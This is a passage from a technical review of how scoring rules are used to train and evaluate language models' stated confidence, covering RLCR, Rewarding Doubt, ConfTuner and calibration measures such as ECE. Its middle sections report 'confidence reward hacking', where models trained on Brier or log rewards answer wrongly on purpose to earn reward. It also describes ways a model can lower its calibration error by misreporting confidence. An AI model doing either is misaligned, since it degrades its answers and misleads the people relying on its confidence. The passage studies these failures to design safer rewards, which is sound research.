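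The researchers trained each model on targets drawn from its own answers. If at least 16 of 20 sampled answers agreed on the year but not the day, the target was the year. As a comparison, they shortened every date from the original model to the same level of precision, choosing the level with the best combined score on the test.

| Answers about dates | Answer accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
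| LFM2.5-1.2B, original | 13.8% | −0.735 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B, shortened to the century | 87.1% | 0.034 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B, trained | 56.0% | 0.035 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, original | 61.0% | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, shortened to the year | 84.0% | 0.293 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 70.1% | 0.375 |

If accuracy is the only measure, the smaller model does best by naming only the century. The combined score corrects for that, but it gives almost the same mark, 0.034 and 0.035, to two very different sets of answers. The scores alone don't show that one set is right 87% of the time and hardly ever precise. Training did not always help. For Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the four models tested, shortening every date to the year scored 0.299, while training scored 0.155.

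A combined score also depends on how much weight it gives to content relative to errors. Suppose a model is 75% sure of the day and 95% sure of the year. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, giving the day has the higher expected score, 0.50 against 0.46. With a penalty of 2, giving the year has the higher expected score, 0.41 against 0.25. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that a fixed penalty ignores how the value of information varies with context.

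Someone who has to pick or train one model needs such an exchange rate and can choose it to suit her product. Readers of a public benchmark don't share one, which is a reason to report answer accuracy, content and the confidence score separately. But a vague model can lead on both accuracy and the confidence score, which will mislead a reader who counts the columns it wins. To prevent this, a benchmark can compare confidence scores only between answers with similar content. It can ask for a city and mark "in Europe" wrong, or have every model rate the same text.

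Reporting scores in separate columns can also reward dishonest confidence if one of the scores depends on the stated confidence. Suppose a benchmark reports the Brier score next to a measure of decisiveness, and developers choose models by weighing the two together. A model that is 70% confident can then do better by stating 75%. A column that scores only the content of an answer doesn't create this incentive, because the content is the same whatever confidence the model states.

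## Which rules work as a training reward?

A developer can use a score to train a model as well as to grade it. In reinforcement learning, the model answers each training question several times, a program gives each response a reward, and the algorithm makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. Training changes the answers as well as the confidences, so a model can raise the score for its stated confidence by answering badly on purpose. On a benchmark this is only an oddity, but training would reinforce it.

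If the reward is minus the Brier loss, the expected reward for an honest model with probability p of being right is −p(1 − p). This is highest when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and on a hard question it is far easier to give an answer that is certain to be wrong. The usual reward for training reasoning models gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states, so stating 99% confidence in a wild guess carries no penalty.

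### How much a right answer has to earn

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier loss of the model's stated confidence. Wu, Liu and colleagues reached the same formula by averaging marks over thresholds.

Once the model has chosen an answer, the reward for correctness doesn't depend on the stated confidence q, so the best report is still p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

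The log score doesn't work the same way. The expected log loss of an honest report is the entropy of p, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), so correctness plus log has an expected reward of p minus this entropy. At p = 0.5 that is 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence gets exactly 0, which beats the expected reward for any honestly reported answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

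| Expected reward with honest confidence | Brier only | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + twice Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 (wrong on purpose) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p = 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| p = 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| p = 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| p = 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The general condition is that a right answer must earn more than a wrong one given with the same confidence, however low that confidence is. This is because when an honest model slightly improves its chance of being right, its expected reward changes in proportion to the gap between what the two answers earn. Damani and colleagues state the condition as S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) < λ, where S(p, 1) is the loss on a right answer given with confidence p, S(p, 0) is the loss on a wrong one, and λ is the reward for correctness.

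For the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2p. Its maximum is 1, at p = 0, so a correctness reward of 1 is just enough. The spherical score has the same maximum. If the Brier loss counts double, the maximum is 2, and a reward of 1 is no longer enough for answers with less than a 50% chance of being right. For the log score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed correctness reward is large enough.

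Limiting the stated confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203 solves this, because the difference then never exceeds ln 202, or about 5.3. The developer can then give a reward of 5.3 for a right answer, or keep the reward at 1 and divide the log loss by 5.3.

None of these rewards trains a model to decline. Under correctness plus Brier, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01, while "I don't know" earns at most 0 if the grader marks it wrong. The model therefore earns more by guessing and stating 10% confidence, which leaves the user to discard the answer.

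### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on facts from more than one paragraph. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

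| | HotpotQA: answer accuracy | Brier loss | ECE | Six other datasets: answer accuracy | Brier loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

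After ordinary training, the model seems to have claimed near-certainty about almost every answer. A model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence would have a Brier loss and an ECE of 0.37, the same as in the table. RLCR removed nearly all of this overconfidence on HotpotQA, but answer accuracy was about one percentage point lower.

The ECE of 0.03 makes the result look better than it is. Always stating 62.1% would have given an ECE of zero and a Brier loss of 0.235. The trained model's loss was 0.21, so its confidences separated right answers from wrong ones only modestly. On the other datasets the ECE was 0.21, less than half the figure for ordinary training but too large for a developer to treat the stated confidences as accurate.

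Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a similar result. Answer accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with ordinary training, but RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. On unfamiliar subjects, it lowered ECE from 0.49 to 0.25. Damani and colleagues also tried a short warm-up in which the model imitated 500 analyses of uncertainty written by a stronger model. This lowered ECE on unfamiliar subjects further, to 0.18, but answer accuracy there fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

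RLCR also has the model analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Telling the RLCR-trained model to skip the analysis raised its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.03 to 0.09, and asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. In the game that Fang and colleagues designed, by contrast, most of the gain came from thinking step by step.

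The trained model's stated confidences could still be inconsistent. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to the same question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. Only one answer could be right, so the sum should not exceed 1. The sum was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets.

### Training the confidence separately

The log score is safe as a reward if it can't influence the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), the model answers first. The algorithm then treats the answer as part of the question and trains only the confidence that follows, a whole number from 0 to 10. A cap keeps the log loss finite at 0 and 10.

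They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while answer accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The model also became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC, the usual measure of this, rose from 0.59 to 0.86. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, and 0.5 means that the confidences carry no information about which answers are right.

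Other models improved less. After the same training, ECE was 0.15 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.13 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.09 for Gemma 2 9B. The Llama model's ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.45 to 0.11 without any medical training, but its ECE on common-sense questions was 0.29, about the same as before.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) holds the answer fixed too, but uses ordinary supervised training with a Brier loss. After the model answers, the method looks up the probability the model assigns to each number from 0 to 100 as its next word. It then calculates the Brier loss for each number and averages the losses, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model has an 80% chance of writing 90 and a 20% chance of writing 50. The loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 0.70. The expected loss is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to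 the answer's percentage chance of being right, such as 67 for a two-thirds chance.

This training used only 2,000 HotpotQA questions and took four minutes on four graphics processors. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama 3.1 model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over five datasets, the Llama model's ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

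Both methods let a developer train the answers for correctness first and then train the confidence with any strictly proper rule. Training the confidence also changes the network that produces the answers, so it could affect their accuracy even without an incentive to answer badly. In the tests of *Rewarding Doubt*, accuracy hardly changed. Each method used only one scoring rule, so neither experiment shows whether the choice of rule matters.

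### Do models answer badly on purpose?

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with many different rewards to find out which ones work. They use the term "confidence reward hacking" for deliberately bad answering. The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's answer accuracy on some of their tests. For the modified HotpotQA, they removed two of the sources at random from each question.

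| Reward | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | Big-Math, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 65.7% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 65.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Correctness + twice Brier | 65.1% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
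| Correctness + log | 64.7% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Correctness + log divided by 5.3 | 65.4% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% | 31.4% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 64.4% | 61.1% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 31.7% |

When the only reward came from scoring its stated confidence, the model stopped answering any questions correctly. By the end of this training, it could reply "Unknown" and state a confidence of 0. Adding a reward for correctness to the log score prevented this on some datasets but not others. On the modified HotpotQA, the model lost about two-thirds of its accuracy on easy questions and nine-tenths on hard ones. It lost almost no accuracy on the ordinary HotpotQA, so a developer who tested only on that dataset would have missed the problem.

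The condition on S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) predicts which rewards are unsafe, but not how much damage they will do. The model was right on only about a third of the hard Big-Math problems, far below the 65% break-even point for correctness plus log, yet it lost only five percentage points there. A model may not learn during training that giving up earns more reward. Tan and colleagues leave the question of exactly when models learn this to future work.

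Dividing the log loss by 5.3 kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training on all the datasets. So the log score can work as a training reward if it is capped and its weight is small enough.

### A hybrid of the Brier and log scores

The hybrid in the last row of the table uses the Behavioral Alignment Score as a reward. It gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. When the stated confidence q is close to 0, right and wrong answers both get a reward close to 0, so the model can't gain by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong.

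The hybrid leaves out the half of the log score that heavily penalizes being right at a confidence near 0. That penalty makes it attractive to give an answer that is certain to be wrong. The hybrid gets its name from its threshold weight, which is about half the Brier weight near 0 and almost the same as the log score's near 1.

The hybrid penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If a model has a 0.7 chance of being right, overstating its confidence by 0.2 lowers its expected reward by 0.130 under the hybrid, while understating it by the same amount lowers the reward by 0.047. Under the Brier score, either error lowers it by 0.04. Tan and colleagues ordered eight rewards by how they treat the two errors, from correctness only, which ignores overconfidence, to the hybrid. The trained models tended to become less overconfident along this order, except for one that often failed to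 follow the answer format. On Big-Math, the hybrid and correctness plus Brier both produced well-calibrated models, so the hybrid's extra penalty had no obvious benefit there.

On DeepMath, the hybrid lowered accuracy on easy problems from 53.1% to 33.1%, though in theory it gives a model no reason to answer badly. One likely explanation is that the theory assumes honest confidence, and models start out overconfident. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time but always states 99%. Its expected reward is −0.19 under correctness plus Brier and −1.77 under the hybrid, while replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence would earn 0. Until the model learns to state 40%, giving up increases its reward under both rules, but by much more under the hybrid.

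### Five proper rules on the same forecasts

A model that forecasts real events can't game its score by giving bad answers, because it has no influence on what happens. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five strictly proper rules in this setting. Three of the five authors, including the lead author, work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software produced the dataset. The other two are Ville Satopää of the business school INSEAD and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania, known for studying human forecasters. The company has an interest in showing that training with these rules works, but no obvious interest in which rule does best.

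The dataset has 8,041 yes-or-no questions about news events from July 2024 to January 2026, such as whether a particular candidate would win Portugal's presidential runoff. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 of the questions and tested it on the other 965, of which 28.5% resolved to yes. The model saw only news from before a cutoff date and had to forecast 7 to 90 days ahead. The data, the number of training steps and the other settings were the same for every rule.

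Besides the log, Brier and spherical scores, they used two rules defined by how much weight they give each threshold t. Beta(2,8) has a weight proportional to t(1 − t)⁷, which is highest at t = 1/8, so it emphasises unlikely events. Beta(8,8) has a weight proportional to t⁷(1 − t)⁷. About 97% of its weight lies between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 50% for the Brier score.

The table gives the results on the test questions, with five forecasts per question. All the scores are losses except AUROC, which here measures how well the forecasts rank events that happened above events that didn't.

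| Trained on | Brier | Log | Spherical | Beta(2,8) | Beta(8,8) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.1835 | 0.0993 | 0.1093 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.1823 | 0.0996 | 0.1078 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.1856 | 0.1017 | 0.1094 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.1859 | 0.1003 | 0.1107 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
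| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.1902 | 0.1093 | 0.1113 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| Not trained | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.2097 | 0.1067 | 0.1297 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Always forecasting 28.5% would give a Brier loss of 0.204. Training reduced the original model's Brier loss by 0.013 to 0.021, and the models trained with the log, Brier, spherical and Beta(2,8) rules scored within 0.0032 of one another. The 95% interval for the improvement is 0.012 to 0.031 for the Brier-trained model and 0.001 to 0.026 for the Beta(8,8) one. Turtel and colleagues give no such intervals for the differences between trained models, so the table is good evidence that training helps but weak evidence about which rule is best.

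Only the log-trained and Brier-trained models did best on the rule that trained them. The spherical and Beta(2,8) models each came third on their own rule, behind those two. The Beta(8,8) model did worst of the five trained models on its own rule, and on Beta(2,8) it did worse than the untrained model. So a developer who cares most about decisions with thresholds near one half may still do better to train on the Brier score than on Beta(8,8).

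The researchers repeated the training three times each for the log and Brier rewards, changing only the random seed.

| Three runs each | Brier loss, range | Mean | Log loss, range | Mean | ECE, range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log reward | 0.1638–0.1670 | 0.1651 | 0.5096–0.5184 | 0.5126 | 0.031–0.063 | 0.043 |
| Brier reward | 0.1635–0.1682 | 0.1662 | 0.5195–0.5268 | 0.5242 | 0.059–0.073 | 0.066 |

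The Brier-trained model's small lead on the Brier score disappeared, and the average AUROC was 0.7395 for both rewards. Brier loss differed by 0.0011 between the rewards, much less than it differed between two runs with the same reward. The log reward had a more consistent advantage on the log score, where all three of its runs beat all three Brier runs, but this would happen by chance one time in twenty if the rewards made no difference.

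Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide forecasting errors into bias, lack of information and noise (variation unrelated to the outcome). They estimated that the Brier-trained models used more of the relevant information and that the log-trained models had less bias and noise. The repeated runs showed the same contrast. Averaging removes noise, so it should help the Brier-trained model more, and it helped slightly more. Taking the median of five forecasts lowered the Brier-trained model's loss from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

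The scoring rule may not have caused all these differences. The Brier-trained model wrote more than twice as much reasoning per forecast as the log-trained one, and the Beta(8,8) model about seven times as much as the spherical one. The rewards also have very different ranges (the capped log loss can reach 6.9, the Brier loss 1 and the Beta(8,8) loss 0.5), so training settings that suit one may not suit another.

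### Why the same ideal report can lead to different models

Under every strictly proper rule, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating its probability of being right. Training rarely reaches that point, and the rules differ in how strongly they push the model toward it. If the model states q and its probability of being right is p, its expected reward changes with q at a rate of (p − q)m(q), where m is the threshold weight. The strength of the correction is therefore the size of the error multiplied by the weight at the stated confidence.

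| Size of the correction when p = 0.7 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Log | 0.63 | 29.3 |
| Spherical | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.50 | 29.0 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.014 | 0.000 |

The rules use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The correction at 0.99 is 47 times as strong as at 0.8 under the log score, and about three times as strong under the Brier score. Beta(8,8) gives practically no correction at 0.99 or near 0, which probably explains why the forecaster trained with it had the worst calibration of the trained models. Most of the events did not happen, so that forecaster had to learn to distinguish a 2% chance from an 8% chance, but its reward was almost the same for both.

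When data are limited, a few confident mistakes can dominate what a model learns from the log score, because the score corrects them so strongly. Some of them may be grading errors like those Sánchez found. With unlimited data, such accidents would average out, but Turtel and colleagues trained for 200 steps of 32 questions each, less than one pass through their training set.

The training algorithm can also change the incentive. Many algorithms compare several responses to the same question and divide the differences in reward by their spread. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. If the event happens, 0.9 has the better Brier score by 0.08. If it doesn't, 0.7 has the better score by 0.32. The honest forecast, 0.7, scores better on average because 0.3 × 0.32 is more than 0.7 × 0.08. But dividing by the spread makes the two gaps the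 same size, and 0.9 scores better 70% of the time, so training rewards overconfidence. Turtel and colleagues left out the division to preserve the scoring rule's incentive, and Tan and colleagues also left it out.

The choice between strictly proper rules also matters when a model rounds its confidence to a few favourite numbers. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time but only ever writes 90% or 99.9%, the two numbers in the earlier comparison. The Brier score would train it to write 99.9%, which is too high, and the log score would train it to write 90%, which is too low.

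### Habits that survive training

Real models do favour certain confidence values. Wang and colleagues found that three open models rarely stated a confidence below 0.5, and trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR to see whether this would change. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise, and the model still used only a few different values for each question. Training had mostly changed how often it used each of its usual values, until its average confidence was about right. Its answer accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on Math500, an easier set of problems, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

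They attribute this to the model learning little about numbers it rarely writes. In each update, the push towards a number is proportional to how often the model already writes it. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right, but states 95% confidence in 98 out of 100 responses and 40% in the other two. If it answers a question eight times, there is an 85% chance that all eight responses state 95%. The algorithm then has no example showing that 40% would have scored better. *ConfTuner* doesn't depend on which numbers are sampled because it calculates the loss for every number, but its push towards each number is still proportional to the model's current probability of writing it.

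Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage called CalibSFT before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 40% of the time, its right responses get a target of 0.7 and its wrong ones 0.2. The targets average out to the success rate, so they don't encourage the model to exaggerate its confidence. They then train the model on equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that it gets used to stating the full range of confidence levels. The model learns to state its confidence from all the responses, but it learns reasoning only from the right ones.

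This stage improved the average Brier loss, ECE and AUROC of all five confidence-training methods it was tested with, without lowering average answer accuracy. Two of the methods were RLCR, which uses a Brier reward, and Rewarding Doubt, which uses a log reward, so the two rewards can also be compared on the same model.

| Average Brier loss | RLCR, mathematics | Rewarding Doubt, mathematics | RLCR, other subjects | Rewarding Doubt, other subjects |
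|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without CalibSFT | 0.144 | 0.155 | 0.311 | 0.251 |
| With CalibSFT | 0.128 | 0.129 | 0.232 | 0.224 |

Without the extra stage, RLCR did slightly better on mathematics, the training subject, and Rewarding Doubt did much better on other subjects. With it, both gaps nearly closed. The two methods differ in more than their scoring rule, because RLCR trains answers and confidence together while Rewarding Doubt trains confidence afterwards. The extra stage also gives the model more training, which could account for part of the improvement. But on other subjects it lowered RLCR's loss by 0.079, more than the 0.061 that separated RLCR from Rewarding Doubt without it. A developer who has ruled out the unsafe rewards may therefore gain more from an extra stage before training that changes how the model states its confidence than from switching between the Brier and log scores.

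## How should calibration be measured, and does that depend on what is valued?

Researchers who train models to state their confidence usually report the expected calibration error (ECE) as a sign of success. To calculate it, they group answers with similar stated confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

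Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence in 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 60% in the other 50, of which 20 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the ECE, their average, is 0.15. Another model gives the same 100 answers but always states 60%. Since 60 of the answers are right, its ECE is zero.

By this measure the second model is better, although a user cannot tell from its confidences which answers to trust. The first model does better on the Brier score, with a loss of 0.225 against 0.24 for the second.

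### What the Brier score adds to calibration

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier loss into three parts. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, which for the first model is (0.1² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.025. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of right answers and the overall share. The groups' shares are 0.8 and 0.4 and the overall share is 0.6, so the resolution is 0.04. Uncertainty is the loss from always stating the overall share, which here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The Brier loss is miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty, which here is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225. The split is exact when all the answers in a group have the same stated confidence.

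The table compares four ways of stating confidence in the same 100 answers. The last row uses the first model's average confidence, 75%, for every answer.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.225 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.200 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Always 75% | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.2625 |

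If a developer knows from other questions that the first model is right 80% of the time when it states 90%, and 40% of the time when it states 60%, they can relabel its confidences to match and get the second row. Relabelling can't separate right answers from wrong ones for a model that always states 60%, because every answer has the same number. Resolution is therefore usually harder to improve than calibration, and ECE does not measure it.

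### Each proper rule has its own measure of miscalibration

In 2009 Jochen Bröcker extended the split to every proper scoring rule. Miscalibration is then the extra loss, under that rule, from stating the model's confidence q instead of s, the group's actual share of right answers. This extra loss is the squared gap, (q − s)², for the Brier score and the relative entropy, s ln(s/q) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − q)), for the log score. Miscalibration contributes 0.063 of the first model's log loss of 0.649.

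Choosing a scoring rule also means choosing a measure of miscalibration, and these measures can disagree. For example, they can differ on whether a model that always states 70% and is right 60% of the time is worse calibrated than one that always states 99% and is right 92% of the time.

| Miscalibration | States 70%, right 60% | States 99%, right 92% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Brier | 0.010 | 0.005 |
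| Log | 0.023 | 0.099 |

The second model's calibration error is half the first's under the Brier score but more than four times the first's under the log score, because the log score gives large weight to thresholds near 1. The second model would badly mislead a user who needs 98% confidence before acting, while the first would not mislead that user at all.

### Grouping, small samples and jumps

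ECE is easy to calculate when a model states only two confidence levels. If it states many, someone has to decide how wide a range of confidence each group covers, and wide groups can hide errors. Suppose a model is right on 40 of 50 answers at 90% confidence and on 30 of 50 at 50%. It is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, and its ECE is 0.10. If all 100 answers are put into one group, the average confidence and the share of right answers are both 70%, so the ECE is zero.

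Narrow groups have the opposite problem, because they contain fewer answers and chance alone produces larger gaps. If a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence in each of ten answers, the share it gets right will differ from 80% by about ten percentage points on average. With 100 answers the typical gap is about three points, and with 1,000 it is about one. ECE counts these gaps as miscalibration, and it uses their absolute values, so they don't cancel out between groups.

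How predictions are grouped can even reverse a ranking. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared image classifiers at many stages of training, after adjusting each one's confidences on separate images. Going from 5 groups to 2,000 could change whether the better classifiers looked better or worse calibrated. With 5,000 test images, 2,000 groups have an average of only 2.5 images each, so chance has a large effect on the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

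ECE can also jump after a tiny change in the confidences. The model that always states 60% and is right 60 times out of 100 has an ECE of zero. If it stated 60.1% on its right answers and 59.9% on its wrong ones, and these fell into separate groups, its ECE would rise to 0.48, while its Brier loss would only fall from 0.240 to 0.239. A user who takes 59.9% and 60.1% at face value will treat them alike, so a measure of how far she would be misled by relying on the stated confidences shouldn't change this much. The jump can still be defended, since someone who knew about the pattern could identify every wrong answer.

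### Lowering the error by misreporting

ECE counts chance gaps between confidence and accuracy as errors, so a model can lower its ECE by giving up information. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, so an honest model states a different number each time. If we group answers only when they have exactly the same confidence, each group contains one answer, and its share of right answers is either 0 or 1. The honest model's expected ECE is 0.48, however large the test is. A model that always states 50% has an expected ECE of about 0.04 on 100 questions. Always stating 50.1% would do nearly as well, even though that number is slightly wrong and the honest model's numbers are exactly right.

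Wider groups reduce the advantage but don't remove it. With n answers in m groups, the honest model's error from chance is roughly proportional to √(m/n), while a constant report's is proportional to √(1/n). Hartline and his coauthors also prove that replacing every confidence with the average confidence never increases the error under the calibration measures in use before theirs, whatever the outcomes. In the running example, always stating 75% leaves the ECE at 0.15 but raises the Brier loss from 0.225 to 0.2625.

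A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast has more ways to misreport. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) uses a sequence that we can describe as weather in three-day cycles. The first day has a 50% chance of rain, the second is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 cycles, the number of wet first days will typically differ from 50 by about four, which gives an ECE of about 0.013.

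Another forecaster says 50% on the first day. If it rains that day, she also says 50% on the second day, when she knows it will be dry. If it doesn't, she says 50% on the third day, when she knows it will rain. Exactly half of the days she called 50% are then wet, so her ECE is zero. But she has concealed what she knew on one day in every three, which doubles her Brier loss from 0.083 to 0.167.

A language model gets no feedback on its answers during an ordinary benchmark, so it can't use this second trick. The constant report is the more realistic danger. A developer who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the lowest ECE may unintentionally pick one that makes the model state the same confidence for every question.

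### Calibration measures that reward honesty

Haghtalab and colleagues call a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by reporting them. Proper scoring rules meet this condition, but they don't measure calibration alone. Someone who says 50% for every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, yet her average Brier loss is 0.25 however many tosses she forecasts. A calibration measure should approach zero in this case and stay well above zero if she keeps saying 70%.

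Haghtalab and colleagues base their own measure on smooth calibration error. This is the largest total you can get by multiplying each forecasting error by a weight that varies only gradually with the forecast. Forecasts of 59.9% and 60.1% get nearly the same weight, so a small change in a forecast can't make the measured error jump. They calculate this error on a random half of the days and average it over all the ways to choose that half. The forecaster in the three-day example can no longer balance a wet day against a dry one, because the sample may include only one of them. An honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest that any strategy could achieve, so misreporting may still lower the expected error, but by no more than that factor.

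Hartline and colleagues remove the remaining incentive for the simpler case in which all the forecasts come before any of the outcomes. Their measure splits the answers into those with confidence below a boundary and those at or above it. For each group, it subtracts the number of right answers from the sum of the confidences and squares the result. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the total number of answers, and averages over all possible boundaries between 0 and 1.

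In the running example, the boundary falls between 60% and 90% with probability 0.3. The two differences are then 30 − 20 = 10 and 45 − 40 = 5, and their squares add up to 125. With probability 0.7, all the answers are in one group, and the squared difference is 15² = 225. The weighted average is 195, and dividing by 100² gives an error of 0.0195.

A squared version of ECE would normally divide each group's square by the size of the group, and the important step is to leave that division out. With the division, chance would add 0.004 to the expected error of an honest model with true probabilities of 80% and 40% if the two kinds of answer were in separate groups, but only 0.002 if they were together. The model would therefore gain by reporting the same confidence for both. Without the division, chance adds 0.002 in either case, because the variances of independent outcomes add up. Misreporting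 therefore can't reduce this part of the error by changing the grouping.

Suppose the test draws its questions at random, half of each kind on average. The honest model's expected error is then 0.0020, and that of a model that always states 60% is 0.0024. These are the two Brier losses, 0.20 and 0.24, divided by the 100 answers. Lu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for squared errors of this type. For a calibrated model, the expected error equals the expected Brier loss divided by the number of answers. The measure is truthful because it retains a small part of the Brier score, and that part shrinks as the test grows. A developer who cares about resolution should still look at the Brier score itself, since noise can easily hide a difference of 0.0004.

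The proof assumes that outcomes are independent. A benchmark that includes the same question three times breaks this assumption, because a model that answers it wrong once is more likely to answer it wrong again. Hartline and colleagues also leave open whether a perfectly truthful measure exists for forecasters who learn the outcomes as they go.

A further problem is that a language model chooses the answer on which its confidence is graded. Lu and colleagues study this for a model that gives a probability to every option and counts the likeliest as its answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, chance contributes p(1 − p) to the total squared error. This is 0.25 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right and 0.21 for one with a 30% chance, so the model can score better by presenting a worse answer as its best. Lu and colleagues correct this by adding a small penalty for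 each wrong answer, which changes the contribution to 1 − p². An honest model's expected reward under RLCR is p², so both methods solve the problem in the same way.

With these corrections, the rankings of image classifiers barely changed with the number of groups. Lu and colleagues warn that this result may not hold for language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Their guarantee about rankings applies only when the remaining miscalibration is small compared with the differences in predictive quality, and these models are often poorly calibrated.

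### Measures based on decisions

Another way to measure miscalibration is by how much a user loses by trusting the stated confidence. *U-Calibration* (2023) defines regret as the forecaster's loss minus the loss from the best constant forecast. Its measure is the largest regret under any bounded proper scoring rule, which covers every user whose stakes are limited. The paper shows that optimising for a single rule, such as the Brier score, can't guarantee low regret for all of these users.

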